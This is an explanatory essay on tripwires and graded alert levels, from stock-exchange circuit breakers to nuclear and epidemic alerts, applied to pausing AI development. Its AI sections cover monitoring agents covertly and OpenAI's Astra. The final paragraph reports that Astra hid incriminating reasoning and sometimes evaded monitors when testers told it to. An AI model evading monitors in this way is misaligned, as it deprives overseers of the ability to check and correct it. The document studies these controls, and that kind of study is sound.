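Nobody knows how far share prices can fall in a day before trading breaks down, so stock exchanges cannot calculate a threshold the way reactor engineers do. American exchanges have still had an automatic halt since 1988. They and their regulators chose round numbers as thresholds and changed them when the results were bad. They could experiment because a halt causes little disruption. It usually lasts minutes, applies to all competitors at once, and ends at a set time. If an AI pause caused as little disruption, developers could tolerate an occasional false alarm, and it would matter less that nobody can calculate the right threshold.

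A stock-exchange *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move by a stated amount. The current US rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Anyone can work out the three index values before trading opens. When the index reaches one of them, the halt begins without anyone's approval.

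### Planned halts instead of breakdowns

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 22.6% of its value. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, described how the trading system failed under the strain. Reports of prices and trades arrived late. By midday the next day, trading had stopped in many individual shares, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, were in financial trouble.

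The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash for President Reagan. It argued that these breakdowns had acted as unplanned circuit breakers. It wanted markets to plan their halts beforehand, because otherwise "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" would stop trading for them. This argument can hold even if halts aren't good for markets, because it assumes only that trading will stop anyway in a bad enough fall and that a planned stop does less damage.

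A halt gives people time to settle their debts. When prices fall, brokers make *margin calls*, demands for cash from customers who bought shares with borrowed money. *Harmonized circuit breakers*, a paper from a British government review of computer trading, explains that if customers cannot find the cash in time, brokers may sell shares to raise it, pushing prices down further.

A halt also gives people time to gather information and buyers time to appear. The New York Stock Exchange quotes the Brady commission as calling it a chance to "pause, evaluate, inhibit panic and publicize order imbalances". Once an exchange has announced that a share has far more sellers than buyers, investors who would buy it at a low price can come forward. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, from the same British review, very fast falls without a halt drive these investors away, because their standing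 offers to buy at a fixed price go out of date before they can withdraw them. After a halt, the exchange can match all the waiting orders together.

Laura Kodres of the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy says the commission partly blamed *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that required investors to keep adjusting their holdings as prices moved. When prices fell, they had to sell, which lowered prices further and required more selling. Gould (1988), testifying on the government's plans, named circuit breakers among the ways to keep declines from "degenerating into self-feeding panics". This feedback is the main reason to think circuit breakers might suit self-accelerating AI research.

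Moser (1990) disagreed that halts would make credit safer, arguing that a halt shifts the credit risk onto the traders who have gained from the fall. Those traders have to wait for their money, so in effect they are lending it to the traders who have lost and may be unable to pay.

### How the thresholds changed

The exchanges adopted their first two thresholds in October 1988 and set them in Dow points. The percentages in brackets show what share of the index those points represented at each date.

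| From | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%), 1 hour | 400 points (19%), 2 hours | none |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 400 points (7%), 1 hour | none |
| Early 1997 | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), 1 hour | none |
| April 1998 | 10%, up to 1 hour | 20%, up to 2 hours | 30%, rest of the day |
| 2013 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

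The 1988 thresholds were meant for disasters. One critic in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* instead wanted a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, then about 5%, so that halts would become "a routine part of the marketplace". The first halt in today's rule is much closer to this proposal than to the 1988 rule.

Over the next eight years the thresholds became much stricter because they stayed fixed in points while the Dow rose. A 250-point fall went from 12% of the index's value to 4.5%. The officials who proposed the numbers had expected a quarterly review, but the exchanges did not raise them until 1997, after the regulators had urged them to more than once. In percentage terms, even the new thresholds were less than half the original ones.

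The circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered a second halt. That halt should have lasted an hour, but it began at 3:30, half an hour before the close, so it ended the trading day. The Dow rose 4.7% the next day.

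The President's Working Group judged the first halt unnecessary, which makes it a spurious trip. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges' computers were coping, there was little sign of panic, and most traders waited out the half hour. The early close could have done more harm. If it had come on a day when many options expired, firms could have lost heavily on positions they had no chance to adjust.

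In April 1998 the exchanges therefore moved to percentages, which stay in proportion as the index rises, and set them at 10, 20 and 30%. These levels proved too high in 2010. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by representatives of the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, says that the industry then in effect chose levels in between. It concedes that "surgical precision in setting these levels is not possible".

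Exchanges arrived at a workable rule by trial and error over 24 years, with one false alarm and one missed crash along the way. They could learn this way because the market recovered from each mistake within days. The method would suit AI only if people could also recover from a missed trip.

AI thresholds could also become outdated, as the 1988 ones did. OpenAI's Critical threshold compares the speed of progress with its speed in 2024. If developers reach five times that speed gradually and safely, they will cross the threshold in what has become an ordinary year. Comparing each year with the one before would avoid this, but it would let the pace rise indefinitely as long as each yearly increase was small.

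### The flash crash and the bands for single shares

On 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The first threshold for a halt was 10%, so trading continued. Even a 10% drop would not have stopped trading, because the 1998 version of the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30, the last hour and a half of the trading day. Its designers had excluded that period to avoid another unnecessary early close like the one in 1997.

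The index also did not show how far some securities fell. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their price at 2:40, but some others traded for as little as one cent. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, another paper from the British review, reports that over 300 traded at 60% or more below their earlier price, and attributes the crash to a temporary lack of buyers rather than news about the companies.

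One automatic halt did trigger that afternoon, at about 2:45, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. The rebound began at around the same time. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but it suggests that a very short stop may be enough when computers do most of the trading and no bad news caused the fall.

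Regulators responded with halts for individual shares. According to the SEC Historical Society, the first version was a trial that began in June 2010 and paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 and 2014 the exchanges replaced it with *limit up-limit down*, which prohibits trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the limits are typically 5% in either direction. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

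The band moves with the price, so a share can lose half its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The market-wide rule measures losses from the previous day's close, so it would catch a slow fall across the whole market. The two rules complement each other much as a reactor's rate trip and level trip do.

Halts for single shares have their own drawback, which is that they are not coordinated with each other. On 24 August 2015 there were roughly 1,300 of them, although the S&P 500's fall never reached 6% and so did not trigger the market-wide rule. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Because funds and shares stopped and restarted trading at different times, traders had trouble working out what a fund was worth. This resembled the uncoordinated halts of 1987 that the Brady commission had wanted to replace.

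Exchanges are now adapting the bands to longer trading hours. According to a Nasdaq filing, in November 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved one exchange's plan to trade 23 hours a day, and in February 2025 it approved another's plan for 22 hours. The market-wide halts apply only during the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver asks for coordinated rules in the extended hours too.

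The exchanges proposed a partial answer on 27 May 2026, an amendment that would add temporary price bands for single shares at night. The SEC (2026) published it for comment. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) gives the hours as 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with preparations for the longer trading day expected to begin on 6 December 2026.

Longer trading hours also shorten the overnight break, which acted as a safeguard though nobody designed it as one. FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Proposes Trading-Halt Rule Change for Corporate Actions* explains that firms had used the break to prepare their systems for events that change a company's shares. NYSE Arca, an exchange that plans to close for only one hour a night, considers that too short for this work and wants to stop trading in the affected share until 8 the next morning. AI research may also lose its informal pauses.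 Human review of code slows work at Anthropic today, and a company that automated the review might need to replace it with a deliberate stop.

### The halts of January 2016 and March 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and one of 7% closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts made prices take longer to reach their new level and added to volatility and speculation, rather than stabilising the market.

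The American rule fired four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each time the index reached only the first threshold.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked nearly as designed. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived too late, and staff at the CME stopped futures trading manually about a minute after each halt began. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

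The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually unsettled, and nobody can know how those mornings would have gone without a halt. The exchanges were also evaluating their own rule.

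Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioned in an MIT Sloan article whether so many halts were needed during "a major fundamental shock". The pandemic had made shares worth less, and a 15-minute halt did not change that. A halt can correct a price that has fallen only because buyers are briefly missing, as in 2010, but it can do little about a fall that has a good reason.

### The magnet effect

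The *magnet effect* is the possibility that a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach its threshold. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund intends to sell shares before the end of the day. If the decline reaches 7%, the fund cannot sell for 15 minutes and may get a lower price afterwards, so it sells now. Buyers who expect a halt have a reason to wait. With more sellers and fewer buyers, the decline grows to 6.5%, a halt looks more likely, and other funds make the same decision.

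The finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in a 1994 model. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile as they neared the threshold, trading surged, and large falls became more likely than large rises. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that this extra volatility made the market more likely to reach the threshold.

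Even in the model, circuit breakers can help or harm investors overall, Chen and his co-authors write in the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). The effect depends on whether people trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or mainly out of irrational speculation, which it usefully interrupts.

Evidence from real markets on the magnet effect is mixed. In 1997 the Dow came within seven points of the first threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered by about 70 points, which is evidence against a strong magnet effect. After the first halt, however, large shares fell by 0.10% a minute, up from 0.03% before it, as traders faced the prospect of an early close at the second threshold. The President's Working Group thought the second threshold had probably had some magnet effect, but would not draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

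In China, a few shares were rising towards their daily price ceiling while the market collapsed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, the pull of that ceiling grew sixfold once the index was within 3% of the circuit breaker. A US advisory subcommittee cited the Chinese experience in 2016 when it suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%.

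The exchanges rejected the suggestion of a magnet effect after March 2020. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that the index had fallen past 7% after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%, and that on 11 March it had fallen by 6.07% and turned back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall on the way to a threshold, and most of these figures describe what happened after the threshold was reached. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening, so there was no approach to the threshold to study.

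The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied the question more directly, using detailed records of trades and quotes from the same days. It found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, by contrast, thought prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the magnet effect depends on how much a trader loses by being caught in the halt. A fifteen-minute halt does most traders little harm, and the evidence of a magnet effect at the American 7% threshold is weak. The signs are stronger where the next threshold would close the market for the day, as in the United States in 1997 and in China in 2016. In both cases that threshold was also only two or three percentage points beyond the first. The MWCB Working Group reached no conclusion about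 the present 20% threshold because the market has never come near it under the current rule. The explanation based on traders' losses remains tentative, since the market approaches a threshold that would close it only on very bad days, when traders would be selling quickly anyway.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a different remedy, a halt triggered by how volatile prices are rather than how far they have fallen. In the paper's model, this weakens the magnet effect.

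### A circuit breaker for AI

The most direct proposal concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers the possibility that many agents working together could become far more capable than any one of them. It proposes keeping such agents in a controlled market with circuit breakers. Warning signs include a rapid increase in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the fast creation of new tools.

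The response would come in tiers. The system would first raise the cost of transactions or limit the number of requests for particular agents or one part of the market. At the highest tier, it would pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues add further triggers for runaway growth in capability, such as the rate at which agents create new agents or a sudden jump in test scores. The system could then quarantine the agents concerned or disable the tools they use to modify themselves. The proposal contains no numerical thresholds.

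It differs from a stock-exchange halt in two ways. Full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, rather than after a fixed time. The operators would also hide the details of their monitoring from the agents to make it harder to game. Secrecy can work when one operator controls every participant, but competing AI companies would probably insist on a public threshold, because each would want to check that the rule had really been triggered and that its rivals had to stop too.

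A circuit breaker for companies would be a short, fixed pause at such a threshold. For example, if a published measure of AI progress doubled within two months, every large developer might have to stop training for 14 days and could then resume automatically. Fourteen days is about 4% of a year, roughly the same share as 15 minutes of a trading day. OpenAI's two-week pause of part of its training in the summer of 2026 suggests that a company can bear a stop of this length. An industry-wide measure could miss a single company accelerating dangerously, as the Dow missed the shares that traded for one cent, so the rule might also need separate thresholds for individual companies.

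It is less clear what the pause would achieve. A trading halt can calm a market because haste causes part of the fall in prices and fades while people wait. AI research accelerates because developers have better tools, and they would still have those tools two weeks later. If research were running at five times its earlier pace, a 14-day pause every quarter would lower the average to a little over four times. The main benefit would have to come from what people did during the pause. Two weeks might be long enough to test the newest models and review the records of their activity, but would often be too short to correct a serious fault.

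The Brady commission's best argument for trading halts also has no obvious equivalent in AI research. The commission argued that a market in free fall breaks down and stops by itself, so a planned halt replaces an unplanned one. AI research might continue without a planned pause, so a developer could reasonably ask why it should accept one.

A magnet effect could appear as a rush to train models. A company that expected a pause might start its next large training run early, hoping to finish in time or win an exemption for work already under way. It might also move computing power from safety tests to training and let AI systems do more of the work with less review, so that the work done just before the pause would be the least careful. If the threshold measured the pace of research, the rush would bring the pause closer and give other companies the same reason to hurry.

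If the pull does depend on how much developers lose when a halt catches them, a 14-day pause with a guaranteed end would cause much less of a rush than an indefinite one. OpenAI's Critical threshold leads to a halt with no fixed end, so it might have a stronger pull. A rule that stops runs already in progress could also remove much of the benefit of starting early. Amodei proposes a fixed wait after every powerful model, which gives developers no threshold to race towards.

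Developers might also slow down as they approached a threshold. A trader gains nothing by holding back to protect the index, because no single trader can keep the S&P 500 from falling 7%. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If each had its own threshold, a company could avoid a pause by slowing down, or try to avoid one by making its progress look slower than it was. Under a shared threshold, a company that slowed down might still have to stop because of its rivals' progress, and it would enter the pause behind them.

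## The case for graded levels: epidemic alerts and nuclear emergency classes

A company that must stop all training at a single threshold will want to set it high enough that the danger is nearly certain, and by then it may be too late. If it sets the threshold low enough to be safe, it will keep stopping for nothing. Supporters of graded levels think people can avoid most of this dilemma, because danger usually grows by degrees and the response can grow with it. A riverside town can move its parked cars when the water reaches three metres, hand out sandbags at four and evacuate at five. Moving the cars needlessly wastes an afternoon, so the town can do it on weak evidence. If the water does reach five metres, people will already have been watching it for hours.

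An *alert level* is one step on a graded scale, with its own set of measures. American nuclear plants have used a four-step scale since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried several scales for epidemics and has had far more trouble with them.

### Four classes of nuclear emergency

A nuclear plant's trip system shuts down the reactor within seconds, while its emergency classes govern how people respond, including which staff come in, which authorities are notified and whether nearby residents evacuate. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and can melt hours later if cooling fails, so there is often time to respond in stages.

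The definitions below come from the NRC's *Emergency Classification*. The dose figures come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), the industry's guide to writing such a scale. Each figure is a percentage of the exposure at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public.

| Class | State of the plant | Possible dose at the site boundary | What the declaration starts |
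|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining | No release that needs an outside response | Staff get ready and follow a set procedure |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Above 1% | Emergency staff stand by; authorities receive plant data |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Above 10% | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff take up their posts |
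| General emergency | Serious core damage has happened or is about to | Above 100% | Protective measures for the public, such as evacuation |

Tired staff would argue over phrases like "declined substantially" during an emergency, so each plant translates the definitions into *emergency action levels*, which the NRC describes as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". A trigger may be an instrument reading, a calculated dose or an event such as an earthquake. An instrument threshold has to lie within the instrument's calibrated range. A plant should not use "off-scale high" as a threshold, since operators may be unable to tell that from a broken gauge. The proposed two-month time horizon for AI would fail this test because it is far longer than METR's tasks can measure.

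Once the indications are available, the operators have 15 minutes to check that they are real, for instance by looking at a second instrument, and to assess them, choose a class and declare it. If they find several problems at once, they declare the highest class that applies, but two alerts do not add up to a site area emergency.

The emergency director, who is in charge of the plant's response, may use judgement to declare a class when the situation fits its definition but no listed trigger covers it. If a threshold is about to be crossed, the director should act as though it already has been. The director has no similar freedom under the guide to withhold a declaration after a valid trigger, except for planned work that goes as expected. Even a brief event requires a declaration, such as when the automatic trip fails and an operator shuts the reactor down by hand a moment later.

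### A plant that loses its power

Suppose a storm brings down the power lines to a plant at 2:00 p.m. The reactor trips, and two diesel generators start up to run the cooling pumps. Losing outside power for 15 minutes counts as an unusual event. Staff also have 15 minutes to declare the event, but both periods start at 2:00, so the declaration is due at 2:15. If staff already know that the lines will be down all afternoon, they should declare it sooner.

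At 3:00 one of the generators fails. The pumps still work, but one more failure would leave the plant without alternating current, so the operators declare an alert by 3:15. At 4:00 the other generator fails, and by 4:15 the plant is in a site area emergency. Batteries keep the instruments working. Monitoring teams set out and evacuation staff go to their posts, although no radioactive material has escaped and the fuel is undamaged.

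The plant's engineers have calculated that it can cope for four hours in this condition. At 5:00, with three of those hours left, the grid company reports that repairs will take until midnight. The director immediately declares a general emergency to give local officials as much time as possible to move people. The director does not have to wait for the fuel to melt or the containment building to leak. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an intact containment building is not a sufficient reason to stay at the lower class, because it is so hard to predict whether containment will survive severe core damage.

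In this sequence, the class rises as fewer protections remain. The operators can count power sources without knowing exactly when the core would be damaged. A scale for AI research could perhaps work similarly. A developer might declare a low level when AI writes most of the code, a higher level when people no longer review all of it, and a still higher level when the automated monitors can no longer follow what the models are doing. The developer would have to decide which protections matter, but would not need to calculate how fast research can safely go.

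Declaring too high a class also does harm. Evacuations kill people, especially the old and sick. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japanese officials attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strains of evacuation and displacement. A graded scale reserves evacuation for the highest class. In 2013, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, American plants declared 29 unusual events, the lowest class, along with three alerts and nothing more serious. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* tells residents that an unusual event poses no threat to public safety. An operator therefore has little to lose by declaring one, and the staff get regular practice at making declarations.

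### The WHO's influenza phases

The WHO's scale for influenza had six phases, which it had just revised when a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Phases 1 to 3 covered animal viruses that infected few people or none. The rest depended on how far the virus had spread between people:

- Phase 4 meant that it could sustain outbreaks in a community.
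- Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region.
- Phase 6, a pandemic, meant sustained outbreaks in at least one country of another region as well.

None of these definitions mentioned how ill the virus made people.

The WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later, then waited six weeks before moving again. By mid-May the virus was spreading in Japan, which belongs to a different WHO region from Mexico and the United States. At the World Health Assembly that month, Britain, Japan and other governments urged the WHO to consider severity before going further. It declared phase 6 on 11 June, when there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said in the same announcement that most patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

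The WHO probably declared phase 6 a few weeks later than the scale's wording required. But the governments that asked for delay had a reasonable complaint. Several had planned for a much deadlier virus and had tied expensive measures to phase 6, including vaccine purchase contracts that took effect when it was declared. A threshold that measured only spread would therefore start a response designed for a severe disease.

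Critics later accused the WHO of having loosened its definition of a pandemic. Until early May 2009, a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and the WHO removed the phrase as swine flu spread. Some suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration. A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. It concluded that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition of the phases, but that the WHO had done too little to clear up confusion. The committee also found the phases needlessly complex and regretted that the WHO had no consistent measure of severity. It recommended a simpler scale and a way of assessing severity alongside it.

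Severity is hard to measure early in an outbreak, which was a good reason to leave it out of the definition. Doctors mostly see the sickest patients at first, which makes a virus look more dangerous than it is, but deaths come weeks after infections, which makes it look less dangerous. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 virus, while researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated the first year's toll at roughly 280,000. A health agency will act too late if it waits for a reliable severity figure, but ignoring severity may lead it to start the wrong response.

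In 2013 the WHO reduced the scale to four phases and told countries to base their measures on their own assessment of risk. This protects a country from an expensive response to a mild virus, but a change of phase no longer comes with instructions.

### One emergency level, then two

The WHO also has a legal alert for any disease, the *public health emergency of international concern*. Until 2025 it had only one level, and the director-general, advised by a committee of experts, either declared an emergency or did not.

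Laboratories confirmed Ebola in Guinea in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 1,700 reported cases and 900 deaths. Internal emails that the Associated Press published the next year showed senior WHO officials worrying in June that a declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking found the delay unjustifiable. It suggested an intermediate alert level that the WHO could use before declaring a full emergency.

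Political delay is probably the most serious objection to alert levels, and defining the levels more precisely cannot fully solve it. The nuclear scale is less prone to delay partly because the people who declare a class work in a control room, have a deadline and answer to a regulator that can penalise them for missing it. The WHO's director-general has no comparable deadline and depends on the cooperation of the countries a declaration may hurt. An AI company that sets its own level also has a conflict of interest, since a higher level may delay its products.

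An all-or-nothing alarm makes the delay worse. When the WHO's emergency committee first met about the new coronavirus in January 2020, several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, citing the measure's "restrictive and binary nature". The WHO declared one a week later, on 30 January. Many governments then did little until March, when the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force in its emergency rules at the time. The recommendations that accompany an emergency don't bind governments either, so the declaration came in reasonable time but obliged nobody to act.

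The amended International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025, add a *pandemic emergency* tier above the existing public health emergency of international concern. To reach the higher tier, an infectious disease must qualify for the lower one and also be spreading widely within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring a faster and closer international response. For each of the first three added conditions, a high risk is enough. The United States rejected the amendments, so they don't apply there.

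This tier might help prevent inaction like that of February 2020 by distinguishing a potential catastrophe from a more limited emergency. It does less to prevent delays like the one over Ebola, which called for a level below the existing emergency. Some governments proposed such a level, but the final text omits it. The WHO may now find the older emergency easier to declare because it is no longer the highest level.

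### Germany's infection thresholds

In May 2020 Germany's national and state governments agreed that a district should tighten restrictions if it recorded more than 50 new COVID-19 infections per 100,000 residents in seven days. The figure had some basis, since officials thought local health offices could trace the contacts of about that many infected people. In November parliament wrote thresholds of 35 and 50 into law, with stricter measures at 50.

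The thresholds then moved repeatedly. In February 2021 political leaders said that shops could reopen widely once the figure was stable below 35. Three weeks later, with the national figure above 60, they allowed some reopening in places where it was no higher than 100. In April a new law, the "federal emergency brake", made restrictions, including a night curfew, automatic in any district that stayed above 100 for three days. Schools had to stop teaching in person above 165. In September, when the infection figure was above 80, parliament made hospital admissions the main indicator instead.

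Parliament had a good reason for the last change. Because of vaccines, 50 infections led to far fewer cases of severe illness than they had in 2020. The change was also convenient, because the current figure was already well above the old threshold. Many revisions made after a threshold has been passed are both justified and convenient, so outsiders find them hard to judge.

The infection count depended on how many people took tests. Suppose 400 people in a district of 200,000 catch the virus in a week, which is 200 per 100,000. If testing finds half of them, the official figure is 100. If it finds a quarter, the figure is 50, although the epidemic is the same. German laboratories carried out about 1.7 million tests in the week before Christmas 2020 and about half as many in the last week of the year. The share of positive results rose from roughly 11% to 16%, which suggests that the count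 was missing more infections than before, even as it fell. Mass testing in schools had the opposite effect in the spring, when a district that tested more could trigger the emergency brake sooner than an equally affected neighbour. AI developers have a similar problem, because a company that tests its models more thoroughly will tend to find dangerous capabilities earlier.

Reporting delays lowered the figures too. Case reports went from laboratories to local offices, then to the states, and then to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. The emergency brake used the figure published each morning, and cases that arrived later did not count retroactively.

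The hospital indicator was worse because its first published value could be about half the final one. It counted patients whose infection had been reported to the authorities in the past seven days, but many people enter hospital a week or more after a positive test, and hospitals often reported them late. In November 2021 political leaders nevertheless set thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 admissions per 100,000 for the federal states, so a state whose final figure was above 6 might at first have appeared to be near 3. The Robert Koch Institute published an estimate that corrected for the delay, but the thresholds applied to the uncorrected figure and were not lowered to allow for the undercount, as a reactor engineer would have done.

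### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of a capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Like the WHO's phases, these levels leave out part of the danger, because they describe what a model can do, which a developer can test early, and not how much harm it is likely to cause.

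A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In 2026 OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment | What changed in practice |
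|---|---|---|
| February | First model treated as High | Release with training to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters and later detection of misuse |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's files, monitoring of all its work with tools, a pause for work below the new standard |
| 1 September | Astra designated Critical | Plans to restrict its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers |
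| 3 September | Astra released, still Critical | Monitoring for unauthorised actions extended to customers' use of tools |

Most of the changes inside the company came in August, at a step the framework does not list as a level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was confident that Astra had passed the threshold. This resembles the nuclear rule on imminent conditions, and it is the best evidence in this case for graded levels. If the only choices had been a full halt or business as usual, acting on uncertain evidence would have been much more disruptive.

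OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If an action was flagged, ChatGPT users might have to review it before continuing, while tasks running through OpenAI's API would stop.

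The evidence for the September designation shows why a cautious middle step is useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Like an off-scale reading, a perfect score cannot show how much further the capability extends, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. The final decision relied on demonstrations and expert judgement as well as scores, and this evidence took weeks to assemble.

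OpenAI restarted its largest postponed training run on 28 August, announced the Critical designation on 1 September and released the model two days later. The restrictions on development were therefore already easing when Astra officially reached the highest level. The framework sets no deadline like the nuclear operators' 15 minutes, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI waited for the evidence or for the release to be ready. The August announcement makes the second explanation less likely, because a company trying to hide the problem would probably not have published its suspicion.

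Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as Astra approached the top level. OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing wording, so it did not move the threshold to avoid reaching it.

The nuclear industry also changes its thresholds, but in a way that others can follow. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 56-page *Summary of IC and EAL Changes in NEI 99-01 Revision 7* (2024) gives reasons for changes, even for deleting a section that users had found confusing. The NRC has since added the revised guide to the methods it accepts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found little documentation of this kind among AI companies. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether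 a company had made a sensible correction or retreated from its commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many taken from older industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The frameworks often qualified important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so a company could reach a level and do nothing without breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments rather than conduct, and OpenAI did more in August 2026 than a reader of such documents might have predicted.

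Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each danger threshold with a measured standard for the protections, and pausing if the company cannot meet it. Such a standard matters more for AI than for a reactor or an epidemic. A nuclear plant can end an emergency when it is stable again, and an outbreak fades, but a model's capabilities don't recede. Astra will stay at Critical, so its safety depends on whether the protections keep up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found Astra better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could.

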